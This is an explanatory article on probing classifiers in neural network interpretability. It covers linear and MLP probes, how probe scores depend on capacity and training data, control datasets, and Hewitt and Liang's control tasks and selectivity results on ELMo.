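# Probing tasks in neural network interpretability: their theoretical basis and their dependence on probe capacity and training data

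## What is a probing task, and what is it meant to show?

A probing task is a prediction problem that researchers use to examine what a neural network has encoded about its input. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a translation, through a series of layers. Each layer outputs a vector (a list of numbers), which the next layer takes as its input. These vectors are the network's representations, and a person cannot read them directly. Researchers therefore record a trained network's representations for inputs with known properties, then train a separate classifier, the probe, to predict one of those properties from the vectors alone. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, researchers usually conclude that the representations contain information about the property.

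The original task is the one the network was trained to do, such as predicting the next word of a text. The probing task, or auxiliary task, is one the researcher chooses for the probe, and the network was not trained to do it.

Probing became established in natural language processing. Older language systems often used features that people had designed, such as parts of speech, and researchers could in principle check how much weight a system gave each one. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, point out that a network trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs has no such features to inspect. Much of the work they survey tests whether the network encodes the old linguistic categories anyway.

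### One example from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model, a network trained to predict the next word, encodes parts of speech. (The figures in this example are invented.) She first freezes the model, so that its weights, the adjustable numbers set during training, can no longer change. She then runs it on texts in which linguists have marked every word as a noun, a verb and so on. At the word "book" in "They book a table", the model's sixth layer produces a vector of 768 numbers, which she stores with the label "verb". "She read the book" yields a different vector for "book", which she stores with the label "noun". After 60,000 words she has 60,000 pairs of vector and label, and the probe will use only these pairs, without access to the sentences.

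She trains the probe on 50,000 of the pairs and holds out the other 10,000 for testing. The probe predicts 9,300 of the 10,000 held-out labels correctly, a held-out accuracy of 93%. The test has to use held-out words because a classifier can score well on its training examples by memorizing them.

Whether 93% is high depends on what it is compared with. If 30% of the held-out words are nouns, a rule that always answers "noun" scores 30% without looking at any vector. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, used this majority baseline in a real experiment of the same kind on word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. The probe reached 94.4% on part of speech with embeddings from skip-gram, a method that learns vectors by predicting neighbouring words. Köhn also estimated a ceiling by giving every word its most frequent label, since a probe can give only one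 answer for a fixed vector such as the one for "book". A language model's vectors vary with the sentence, so that ceiling does not apply to them.

### Linear probes and multi-layer perceptrons

The simplest common probe is linear. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, write it as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the representation, W is a table of weights with one row for each possible label, and b holds one extra number per label. Wh + b gives each label a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If h has 768 numbers and the labels are twelve parts of speech, the probe has 9,216 weights and twelve extra numbers to learn.

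For example, suppose h is (1.5, −0.5), the row for "noun" is (1, 0), the row for "verb" is (0, 1), and b is zero. The scores are then 1.5 for noun and −0.5 for verb, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

Training adjusts W and b to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, measured in bits. If the word in the tiny case is a noun, the cross-entropy is −log₂ 0.88, or about 0.18 bits; if it is a verb, the cross-entropy is about 3.07 bits. Unlike accuracy, cross-entropy depends on how confident the probe is. A probe that always gives the right one of two labels a probability of 0.51 and a probe that always gives it 0.99 both have perfect accuracy, but their cross-entropies are 0.97 and 0.01 bits.

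Köhn proves that a linear classifier of this sort divides the space of vectors into convex regions, one per label, so high accuracy means that the nouns lie together in one undivided region, the verbs in another, and so on. A property need not be laid out this way. For example, a representation might consist of two numbers, u and v, each either 0 or 1, and the property might hold when exactly one of them is 1. No straight line separates (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right.

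A multi-layer perceptron can classify all four cases correctly. It is a small neural network with at least one hidden layer of units between the vector and the scores, and each hidden unit applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Two hidden units, p = max(0, u + v) and q = max(0, u + v − 1), are enough here. The output p − 2q equals 1 when exactly one of u and v is 1, and 0 otherwise.

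### What the score depends on

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives a notation for the parts of a probing experiment. The original model f maps an input x to an output, and its developers trained it on an original dataset, D_O. The representation of x at layer l is f_l(x). The probe g predicts the property z from f_l(x), and the researcher trains and tests it on a probing dataset, D_P, of inputs labelled with z. In the example above, f is the language model, l is 6, z is the part of speech and D_P is the collection of 60,000 labelled words. Belinkov writes the score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P). The 93% score depends on all four, although people tend to report it as a property of f alone.

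Published results show this dependence. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) probed encoders, networks that compress a whole sentence into one vector. One probing task was to predict the depth of the sentence's grammatical tree (the longest path from its root to a word), grouped into eight classes. Always choosing the most common class gives 17.9% accuracy. The first row of the table is the reference case, which uses a perceptron to probe a BiLSTM, an encoder that reads the sentence in both directions. Every other row changes one thing about that case.

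| Change to the set-up | Accuracy on tree depth |
|---|---|
| None: BiLSTM trained on English–French translation, perceptron probe | 51.7% |
| Original task and data: judging whether one sentence follows from another | 41.6% |
| Architecture of f: a convolutional network | 44.6% |
| Training of f: none, random weights on top of ready-made word vectors | 46.2% |
| Probe g: linear (logistic regression) | 45.7% |

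Using a different probe changed the score by six points, more than replacing the encoder's trained weights with random ones did. The encoder with random weights also scored higher than the one trained on sentence inference.

A probe's result also depends on the layer it is attached to. Alain and Bengio attached linear probes to sixteen successive points in ResNet-50, an image classifier, and had each probe predict the object in the picture. The probes' error fell from 94% at the shallowest point to 31% at the deepest.

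The probing dataset can affect what a probe learns. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) built a task in which the probe had to decide whether a given word occurs in a given sentence. When they drew the absent words at random from the whole corpus, the probes tended to memorise which words usually went with "yes" and which with "no", so they redrew the absent words from those that also served as "yes" examples elsewhere. Conneau and colleagues took a similar precaution in their verb tense task by keeping every target verb form from appearing in both the training and test data.

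### Probing as a measurement of information

Researchers often describe a probe's result in terms of information, and this description can be made exact. The entropy of a label is the uncertainty about it before looking at a representation. It equals the sum of −p log₂ p over all labels, where p is each label's frequency. If half of all words are nouns, a quarter verbs and a quarter adjectives, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

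Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the label. Suppose half the words in a dataset are nouns, a quarter are verbs and a quarter are adjectives, so the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 1.5 bits. If the representation fully determines whether a word is a noun but contains nothing that separates verbs from adjectives, no uncertainty remains for the nouns and one bit remains for each of the other words. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the mutual information is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit.

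An ideal probe would have a cross-entropy of 0.5 bits on these words. A real probe does worse, say 0.8 bits. Subtracting that from the entropy of 1.5 bits gives an estimate of 0.7 bits, which is below the true value of 1 bit. In this sense, as Belinkov notes, training a probe can count as estimating the mutual information between the representation and the property.

Alain and Bengio found that linear probes became more accurate at deeper layers of a network, even though no layer can add information about the property being probed, such as whether a photograph contains a lion. This limit follows from the data processing inequality, because each layer computes its vector from the previous layer's vector alone. Accuracy can still rise if it reflects how conveniently a layer arranges the information rather than how much of it there is. They illustrated this with a picture of a lion next to the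 same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain everything in the picture, but a person could not quickly recognise the lion from them.

### How the method spread

The earliest studies that fit the pattern date from 2015 and examined word embeddings. Besides Köhn's, they include *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (Gupta, Boleda and colleagues, 2015), which trained logistic regressions to predict facts about countries from the vectors of their names and tested them on countries not used in training. On yes-or-no facts, such as membership of an organisation, accuracy was 0.90, against 0.86 for always giving the more common answer and 0.96 for an upper bound. The regressions also predicted telephone calling codes well, since those codes follow geography. They did worse than the baseline on the ISO standard's numeric country codes, which run roughly alphabetically.

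In 2016 Alain and Bengio introduced the term "probes" for their linear classifiers, which they compared to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without disturbing it. Adi and colleagues used the term "auxiliary prediction tasks" and tested sentence vectors for length, word content and word order. Given vectors from an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input sentence, their probe chose the correct one of eight length classes 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 20.1% for always guessing the most common class. Given plain averages of word embeddings, it was still correct 45% to 65% of the time, although averaging does not obviously preserve length. They favoured the statistical explanation that word vectors scatter around zero, so averaging more of them tends to produce a vector closer to zero.

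Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, used probes more ambitiously, to test which procedure a network follows. They trained a small recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, to solve bracketed sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), and considered two procedures it might be following. A recursive procedure works out each bracket separately, so its value after the 3 is −1. A cumulative procedure keeps a running total of the whole expression, so its value at that point is 6. For each procedure, they trained a probe, which they called a "diagnostic classifier", to predict the sequence of intermediate values from the network's states. On expressions with nine numbers, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with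 the recursive values, and they concluded that the network roughly follows the cumulative procedure.

Conneau and colleagues gave the method its present name in 2018, when they published ten "probing tasks" for sentence vectors, each with 100,000 training sentences. They hoped the tasks would become a standard benchmark.

### What researchers concluded from the scores

These studies used the same procedure but interpreted a high score differently, as the wordings collected in Belinkov's review show. A 2017 study of translation systems by Belinkov and others took the probe's accuracy as a proxy for the quality of the representation. Conneau and colleagues wrote that a successful probe shows that the encoder is storing "readable tense information". In 2016, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik wrote of testing the extractability of semantic information. Hupkes and colleagues made the strongest claim,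 taking high accuracy as a sign that the information is "indeed computed by the network", and thus as evidence of how the network performs its own task.

Different evidence would refute each of these claims. Readability depends on both the representation and the kind of probe reading it, and a given probe's held-out score is fairly direct evidence of it. Quality depends on the purpose, since vectors from which a probe recovers parts of speech may still be poor material for translation. A claim that the network uses the property concerns f's behaviour on the original task, which the probing procedure does not measure after recording the vectors. Hupkes and colleagues partly addressed this problem by choosing a linear probe, both because it should only read out what is there without computing anything complex itself and because their network's own output layer reads the same states linearly.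 The network could therefore plausibly use what the probe finds, but this does not show that it does so.

Researchers have also interpreted low scores in different ways. Hupkes and colleagues took low accuracy to suggest that the information is not represented. Adi and colleagues' premise was that if no classifier can be trained to predict a property, the property is not encoded, or not encoded in a useful way, given how people are likely to use the representation. This qualification matters because a probe can miss information that is present. In the case of u and v above, the vector fully determines the property, yet a linear probe gets a quarter of the cases wrong. Conneau and colleagues found a practical example when they probed for which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. The BiLSTM trained as an autoencoder scored 17.5%, against 58.3% for the one trained on English–French translation,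 even though reproducing a sentence would seem to require keeping its words. They did not infer that the words were missing, but suggested that the vectors store them in a complex way, "not easily readable" by their probe.

Belinkov observes that probing researchers often used terms such as "quality" and "readability" without defining them precisely, and that early researchers largely assumed that the model f uses whatever information the probe g finds. Belinkov and Glass had earlier written in their survey that the probing approach "is usually taken for granted".

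## Why should an auxiliary task say anything about the original task?

Suppose a probe can recover the tense of the main verb from the vector that a translation system computes for an English sentence. The conclusion that the system uses tense when it translates depends on further assumptions, any of which could be false without changing the probe's score.

### What has to be true

One assumption is that the property helps with the original task. Tense surely matters to translation, but a network learns from a particular dataset, which may offer other ways to reach the right answer. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, describe datasets as imperfect proxies for tasks, because they can contain features that happen to correlate with the correct answer and make the intended skill unnecessary. The assumption is false if a network does just as well without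 access to the property. Belinkov and Glass mention a related result about grammar. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, networks that learned their own tree structures did better than networks trained with linguists' trees, and the learned trees did not resemble those of known linguistic theories.

Probing also relies on two assumptions about training, that it keeps every helpful property and that it discards every unhelpful one. The first implies that a property missing from the representations was unhelpful, and the second that a property found there was helpful. Researchers who infer from a high probe score that a property helps need the second assumption, and one network that encodes a property useless for its task would refute it. The first is harder to refute, because a researcher would have to show that a network lacks a property that would help it, and the probe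 may have missed that property.

Finally, the later layers have to use the property in the same form as the probe does. This is false if changing only the information that the probe uses leaves the network's output the same. Testing this directly requires an intervention, an experiment that edits or removes part of a representation.

### The case for the link

If a network's output reliably reflects a property of the input, then any layer through which all the information passes must encode that property, since later layers can't restore information that an earlier one has lost. For example, a system that picks the right French tense from a single vector for the English sentence must have encoded the clues to that tense in the vector. But this doesn't justify the converse inference that probing researchers want to make, from finding a property encoded in a layer to concluding that the network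 uses it.

Inferring from a probe's success that a property matters to the original task requires a reason to think that networks discard information they do not use. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), whose account Saphra and Lopez (2018) discuss in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, propose that a network first learns to represent its input well and then compresses the representation, keeping only the elements relevant to the output. If the compression were complete, a probe could find only properties that mattered to the original task.

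Another argument is that a language model uses its own representations much as a linear probe does, because its last step is a linear classifier. In the two-layer model that Saphra and Lopez trained, the top layer's vector h goes straight to a softmax layer. In its standard form, such a layer works like a linear probe that predicts words instead of parts of speech. It scores each word k as w_k·h plus a constant, where w_k is that word's row of weights. Given suitable weights, the output layer could therefore extract anything from h that a linear probe can. Hupkes and colleagues gave this as part of their case for linear probes.

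The output layer may not have those weights. Suppose h consists of three numbers, the third of which is 1 for past tense and 0 for present, and every word's row of weights has a zero in third place. A linear probe can then read tense perfectly, but changing the third number has no effect on the next-word probabilities. More generally, adding a vector v to h changes the score of word k by w_k·v. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so v has no effect on the output whenever w_k·v is the same for every word. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there may be no direction that has no effect at all, but there can still be directions that have very little.

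Below the top layer the argument gets weaker. In the same model, the first recurrent layer passes its vector to a second one, an LSTM, which combines it with a record of earlier words. An LSTM contains gates, units that control what the layer keeps. Each gate takes a weighted sum of its inputs and squashes the result to a number between 0 and 1, just as a linear probe with two labels does. So the next layer can easily pick up any yes-or-no property that a linear probe can read. It can also combine many such units to detect properties that no linear probe can read, such as whether exactly one of two numbers is 1. A linear probe's failure at a middle layer is therefore only weak evidence that the network can't use the property.

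Some evidence suggests that networks tend to use properties that are easy to extract from their representations. Belinkov cites Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that the more easily a property could be extracted, the more consistent the model's predictions were with it. This is a correlation across cases, so it supports a general tendency but does not justify inferring, in any single experiment, that a model uses a property because it can be extracted.

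### When probe scores and performance come apart

The property plainly matters in translation. The English sentence "He made dinner" becomes "Hizo la comida" in Spanish if the speaker presents the cooking as completed, and "Hacía la comida" if the speaker presents it as under way. French forces a similar choice between two past tenses. The English simple past does not mark the difference, so a translation system has to infer it from the rest of the sentence. For example, "I owned a car" calls for one French tense and "I owned a car for two years" for the other.

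Vanmassenhove, Du and Way (2017), in *Investigating 'Aspect' in NMT and SMT*, labelled English sentences with the tense used in their French or Spanish reference translations. They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the vectors that a neural translation system computed for the English sentences. The probe was right 90% of the time, but according to Belinkov and Glass, the tense in the system's own translations was correct only 79% of the time. Vanmassenhove and colleagues concluded that some of the information is lost during decoding, when the system turns the vectors into a translation.

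The 11-point gap is evidence against the assumption that later layers read everything the probe reads, but it does not cleanly measure how much they leave unread, because the comparison favours the probe. The probe was trained only to choose between two tenses, while the decoder has to produce a whole sentence, and tense accounts for only a small part of its training loss. The probe may also do some of the inference itself. If the encoder stores the verb "owned" and the phrase "for two years" separately, a linear probe can learn to weigh the two clues against each other, even if the translation system never combines them. At 79%, the system was still far from ignoring tense, but it used tense less than the probe's accuracy suggested.

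Networks that are better at the original task can score worse on probes, whereas they would tend to score better if the probed properties helped with the task. *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?* (Cífka and Bojar, 2018) found this pattern in systems of several designs that translated English into Czech or German and compressed each sentence into a vector of fixed size. The study measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores the overlap in word sequences between a translation and a human reference. It tested the vectors on ten classification tasks, including sentiment and question type, and on how closely the vectors of similar sentences resembled each other. Across the Czech systems, the scores for the representations had an average correlation of −0.57 (± 0.31) with BLEU. The pattern was weaker for German. Among the Czech systems with a sentence vector, the one with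 the highest BLEU score (18.4) averaged 70.0% on the classification tasks, while the one with the lowest (5.4) averaged 73.0%.

These systems differed in design as well as translation quality. Many used attention heads, each of which computes a weighted average of the encoder's states, and the sentence vector concatenates these averages. Among the Czech systems, the number of heads correlated positively with translation quality (0.87) and negatively with the representations' scores (−0.81 on average). Cífka and Bojar noticed that the heads tended to divide a sentence into segments of roughly equal length. When a phrase moves from the start of a sentence to its end, as the subject does in many paraphrases, it is therefore encoded in a different part of the vector. This could lower the scores even if no information is lost. Among the four Czech systems without heads, the best translator also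 had the highest average accuracy on the classification tasks. Four systems are too few to establish a trend, but these results suggest that the design of the vector accounts for much of the negative correlation between translation quality and representation scores.

A translator also may not need to represent sentiment as such, since it can carry over the words that express it. Cífka and Bojar similarly speculate that a system that can follow the source text superficially will do so, and will use its capacity to match the wording of the target. Belinkov and Glass mention another possibility, based on a finding by Artetxe and colleagues (2018) that word embeddings can hold information that shows up only after a linear transformation. This would matter most for the similarity tests that compare vectors directly, because a trained linear classifier can make up for such a transformation.

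Comparing one network with itself at different stages of training avoids differences in design. Saphra and Lopez trained a language model for 50 passes over more than 227 million words of Wikipedia. After each pass, they trained small perceptrons as probes to predict linguistic tags, such as parts of speech, from the model's representations. The probes' scores stayed roughly level throughout, while the representations changed substantially and the model became better at predicting words.

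For comparison, Saphra and Lopez used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which doesn't require a probe. It takes two sets of vectors for the same words, here from the language model and from a separate network trained to predict tags. It drops the directions in which the vectors vary least, keeping 99% of the variance. It then finds a weighted sum of the numbers in each set so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across all the words, and repeats this for further pairs of sums. High correlations suggest that the two networks represent similar information. By this measure, the language model's recurrent layers became more similar to those of the tagging network during training, while its embedding layer became less similar. They concluded that probes are "ineffective for understanding learning dynamics".

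The level scores may be accurate. The first measurement came at the end of the first pass, after the model had seen the whole training text, and the model may have learned word classes well before then. The later changes would then concern something else. The same study also found that the model learned parts of speech earlier than the topic of a text, which fits this explanation. Saphra and Lopez suspected instead that the probe was memorising which tag goes with which word, which is possible because many words nearly always have the same tag. Its score would then hold steady as long as the vectors still identified the words. Both explanations predict level scores after the first pass, but measurements within that pass could help to distinguish them, particularly alongside an untrained baseline.

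The SVCCA scores do not show which explanation is correct either, because a tagging network's vectors contain more than tags. Even networks trained on randomly shuffled tags were somewhat similar to the language model. Under either explanation, the model kept improving at its original task while the probes' scores barely changed, so the probes did not measure what produced the later improvement.

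### Control datasets

All of this evidence concerns properties that might help with the original task. Ravichander and colleagues instead built tasks in which a property could not help, to see whether networks would encode it anyway. The original task was again to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. From the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI, they selected those in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because the main verbs in this control dataset are all in the past tense, their tense cannot help a network tell one answer from another. They made two more control datasets in the same way, one in which every sentence had a singular subject and one in which every sentence had a singular object. The three datasets contained 69,652, 102,452 and 43,178 training pairs, respectively.

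They trained four kinds of sentence encoder on each control dataset. One added up the sentence's word embeddings. The other three were BiLSTMs, which summarised the sentence by their last state, the average of their states, or the largest value in each dimension across their states. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on random MultiNLI samples of the same size, in which the property varied. They then probed all the encoders for the property with a perceptron with 200 hidden units, using sentences in which the property varied. As in Conneau and colleagues' tense task, the words that carried the property in the probe's test data did not appear in its training data. A probe that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

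The table shows results for the BiLSTM that averages its states. The encoders in the table's upper half started from GloVe, a set of pretrained word embeddings, and those in the lower half started from random embeddings.

| Word embeddings at the start | Training data | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Property varies | 82.9% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| GloVe | Property constant | 82.8% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
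| Random | Property varies | 63.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Random | Property constant | 63.1% | 69.1% | 63.8% |

Making the property useless for the task hardly changed the probing scores. Across four encoders and three properties, with GloVe embeddings, the average drop was 0.8 points and the largest was 2.6. The encoders had also learned their restricted task. For example, on test pairs all in the past tense, the averaging BiLSTM judged 65.1% of inferences correctly after training on the control dataset and 63.5% after training on the mixed sample.

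The embeddings mattered far more than the task did. In a separate comparison on the full MultiNLI data, replacing GloVe with random starting embeddings lowered the accuracy of the tense probes by 12 to 24 points, depending on the encoder. GloVe vectors were trained earlier on a different objective, and Ravichander and colleagues argue that probing a network built on them mixes the results of two tasks. A high score for tense in such a network may be weak evidence that judging inferences requires tense.

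The probes still did better than chance with random starting embeddings, and they did equally well for both kinds of training data. This does not show that the encoder learned the property during training, because probes on an encoder with random weights might do as well.

The control is also less strict than it sounds. The researchers used a parser to identify tense and number, and on the standard probing sentences this procedure matched the existing labels only 88% to 89% of the time. The control datasets therefore probably contain some examples with the wrong value. They also selected sentences only by the main verb, subject or object. A past-tense sentence can contain another verb in the present tense, so distinguishing verb forms in general could still be useful to a network.

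Ravichander and colleagues avoided these problems with an artificial task. The premise and the hypothesis were strings of the letters a and b, up to 30 letters long, and the hypothesis followed from the premise if both began with the same letter. The researchers then inserted the letter c after the first letter of some strings, according to four different rules, and trained a BiLSTM on 20,000 pairs for each rule. It reached 100% accuracy on the original task every time. The probe had to predict whether a string contained a c. The figures below are for an encoder with 200 units, and always predicting the more common answer would score 50.2%.

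| Strings that contain a c | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random half of all strings | 90.3% |
| Premises that begin with a | 93.6% |
| Premises and hypotheses that begin with a | 91.1% |
| Both strings, whenever the hypothesis follows | 100.0% |

Under the last rule, c reveals the answer, so representing it helps the network do the task. Under the first rule, c is noise, yet the probe still recovered it nine times out of ten. Ravichander and colleagues call this incidental encoding. At least for this network, it refutes the assumption that training discards information the task does not need.

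### Why an unneeded property survives

Training changes a network only in ways that affect its error. For a softmax output layer, the pull of training on the representation h is proportional to the sum over all answers k of (p_k − y_k)w_k, where p_k is the probability the network gives to answer k, and y_k is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The pull along a direction v is therefore the sum of (p_k − y_k)(w_k·v). If moving h along v doesn't change the output probabilities, then w_k·v is the same for every answer. The p_k and the y_k each sum to 1, so the differences p_k − y_k sum to zero, and the pull along v is zero. The error therefore creates no pressure to strengthen or erase information stored in that direction.

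In the artificial task, the letter c alters the BiLSTM's state as soon as the network reads it. A trace of it can then persist to the end of the string, unless the network uses that capacity for something else. Consistent with this, when Ravichander and colleagues varied the encoder's size from 10 to 600 units, accuracy on the original task stayed the same, but the probe did worse on the smaller encoders. Compression of the kind that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby describe may well occur when a network is short of capacity. A large network with an easy task is under much less pressure to compress, so a probe can find a lot of information in it that the task doesn't require.

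For this reason, Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. A property that is absent from a layer through which all the information passes cannot influence anything the network does afterwards, whereas a property that is present may or may not. However, absence is hard to establish, because a probe can miss a property that is present.

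## How does probe capacity change the result?

A probe's capacity is the range of input-output relations it can fit, which depends on its architecture, its size and any limits on its training. A researcher who suspects that a probe has missed a property can try a probe with more capacity, which is less likely to miss it but can also succeed at a task that the network never learned.

If a network gives every sentence x a different representation h = f(x), then f has an inverse f⁻¹ that recovers the sentence, and any property z of the sentence equals z(f⁻¹(h)), a function of h alone. A probe with enough capacity and labelled examples can learn that function, even if the network's training had nothing to do with z. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) raised this problem, and Hewitt's companion blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, illustrates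 it with a camera. People can train a classifier to recognise objects in a camera's photographs without concluding that the camera has learned to recognise them.

Real probes have limited capacity and training data, so they can learn only so much for themselves. To measure how much a given probe can learn, Hewitt and Liang trained it on a second task, with labels that no network could have encoded in advance.

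### Building a control task

The method depends on the difference between word types and word tokens. A type is a word as it appears in a vocabulary list, and a token is one occurrence of it in a text. If "book" occurs three times, those occurrences are three tokens of one type.

The control task for part of speech uses the same texts, vectors and 45 tags as the real one. For each word type, Hewitt and Liang drew one tag at random, with each tag's probability equal to its share of tokens in the real data, and gave that tag to every token of the type. If they drew the preposition tag for "book", the word is labeled a preposition both in "They book a table" and in "She read the book". They then trained a new probe of the same design on these labels. Its accuracy on held-out sentences is the control accuracy.

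To tag "book" correctly in the control task, the probe has to identify the word from its vector and memorise its tag. The vector can help only with the first step, because the tag was assigned at random. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In Belinkov's notation, it equals PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P) − PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P,Rand), where D_P,Rand is the dataset with random labels.

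Each word type must get a single random label for memorisation to show up in the held-out score. A probe that has learned the label of "book" then gets later occurrences right too. If every token drew its own label, a probe could memorise the whole training set and still do no better than chance on new tokens. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a control of roughly this kind, with labels shuffled across sequences. On a parity task with two possible answers, the average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. Selectivity then differs little from accuracy minus chance, so the control barely measures the probe's ability to memorise. Memorising one label per type would also work well on real parts of speech, and Saphra and Lopez suspected their own probes of doing this.

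Even a perfect memoriser has to guess the labels of types that were not in its training data. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) note in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the best solution to a control task is a look-up table with no learned parameters. The table returns the label that the type had in training, or the most common label if the type is new. Suppose 3% of held-out tokens belong to new types, and the most common label is wrong for 85% of those. The table's accuracy is then 1 − 0.03 × 0.85, or about 97.5%.

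Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency edges. In a dependency tree, every word except the root attaches to another word, its head; in "She read the book", "book" attaches to "read". The real task is to predict the position of the head. Because the available positions depend on the length of the sentence, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules instead of a fixed position. Depending on the rule, all tokens of that type attach to themselves, to the first word, or to the last word.

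### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model that computes a vector for each word from its characters and adapts it to the context in two recurrent layers. They trained the probes on the first recurrent layer's outputs for 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank. The perceptrons had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For dependency edges, they used a bilinear probe instead of a linear one. It scores a pair of words with vectors h_i and h_j by h_jᵀAh_i, where A is a matrix of learned weights.

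| Task | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

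On parts of speech, the linear probe and the perceptrons are almost equally accurate, but the perceptrons are far better at learning arbitrary labels, partly because they are larger. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so the linear probe has 45 × 1,024 = 46,080 weights, whereas the perceptron with one hidden layer has about 1.07 million. A linear probe also has to fit all the word types that share a tag into one convex region, which is difficult when tags are assigned at random and those types are scattered across the space. A perceptron can combine its hidden units to give the same tag to many separate regions.

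The linear probe got 71.2% of the random labels right. Accuracy is the share of tokens labelled correctly, so a probe can score well by learning the labels of the most common words. Linear probes can therefore memorise a considerable amount, despite their reputation for only reading out information already in the representation.

Hewitt and Liang suggest that the perceptron's extra 0.1 points on parts of speech may come from its greater capacity, and a gain that small is weak evidence about ELMo in any case. On dependency edges, the perceptrons scored 3.3 and 4.9 points higher than the bilinear probe. For this task, they accept that a bilinear function may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure, and that a researcher might reasonably choose a perceptron despite its low selectivity.

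The score of −0.7 means that the perceptron learned the arbitrary rules slightly better than it learned real grammar. Memorising facts about each word type can explain only part of the 92.3%, because a word's real head depends on the rest of the sentence. "Book", for example, attaches to a different position in almost every sentence.

### Limiting what the probe can learn

To find probes that were both accurate and selective, Hewitt and Liang varied five other aspects of the set-up besides the type of probe:

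- **Hidden size.** They reduced the perceptrons' 1,000 hidden units to as few as two for parts of speech and five for dependency edges. The equivalent for a linear probe is to limit the rank of its weight table. A rank-10 probe first reduces the vector to ten weighted sums and then scores the labels from those ten numbers.
- **Weight decay.** This adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss.
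- **Training data.** They cut the 39,832 sentences to 4,000 or 400.
- **Dropout.** This sets a random share of the numbers to zero at each training step, here between 20% and 80%.
- **Early stopping.** They ended training after as few as 1,500 steps, compared with a default limit of 100,000.

The next table gives results for some of these settings. "Perceptron" means the one with a single hidden layer.

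| Task and probe | Change | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | Dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Part of speech, linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech, perceptron | Dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Part of speech, perceptron | Small hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | Dropout 0.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
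| Dependency edges, bilinear | Weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Dependency edges, perceptron | Dropout 0.4 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Dependency edges, perceptron | Weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

Shrinking the hidden layer worked best for parts of speech. The perceptron's accuracy fell by 0.1 points on the real task and about 12 on the control task, so most of its 1,000 hidden units had done little except help it memorise. Real-task accuracy fell more for dependency edges. Weight decay raised the perceptron's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its real-task accuracy from 92.3% to 90.5%, below the 91.0% of the bilinear probe with weight decay. After tuning, only the perceptron with two hidden layers was still more accurate than the bilinear probe, at 92.8%, and its selectivity was just 3.0.

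How well a probe memorises depends on more than its number of weights. Hewitt and Liang give the size of the small perceptron's hidden layer as 10 units in one place and 45 in another. With 10 units, the perceptron has exactly as many weights as the rank-10 linear probe (10,690, excluding bias terms), and with 45 it has about as many as the full linear probe. Yet its control accuracy is 80.6%, compared with 64.0% for the rank-10 probe and 71.2% for the full linear probe. The nonlinear step in the hidden layer must account for much of this difference.

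Dropout helped the linear and bilinear probes but had little or no benefit for most of the perceptrons. On parts of speech, it slightly improved the perceptrons' memorisation. Early stopping made little difference on parts of speech but made the perceptrons more selective on dependency edges. Researchers normally use such methods to narrow the gap between training and held-out accuracy. In a control task, memorised labels carry over to held-out tokens, so a probe can memorise a great deal without creating that gap.

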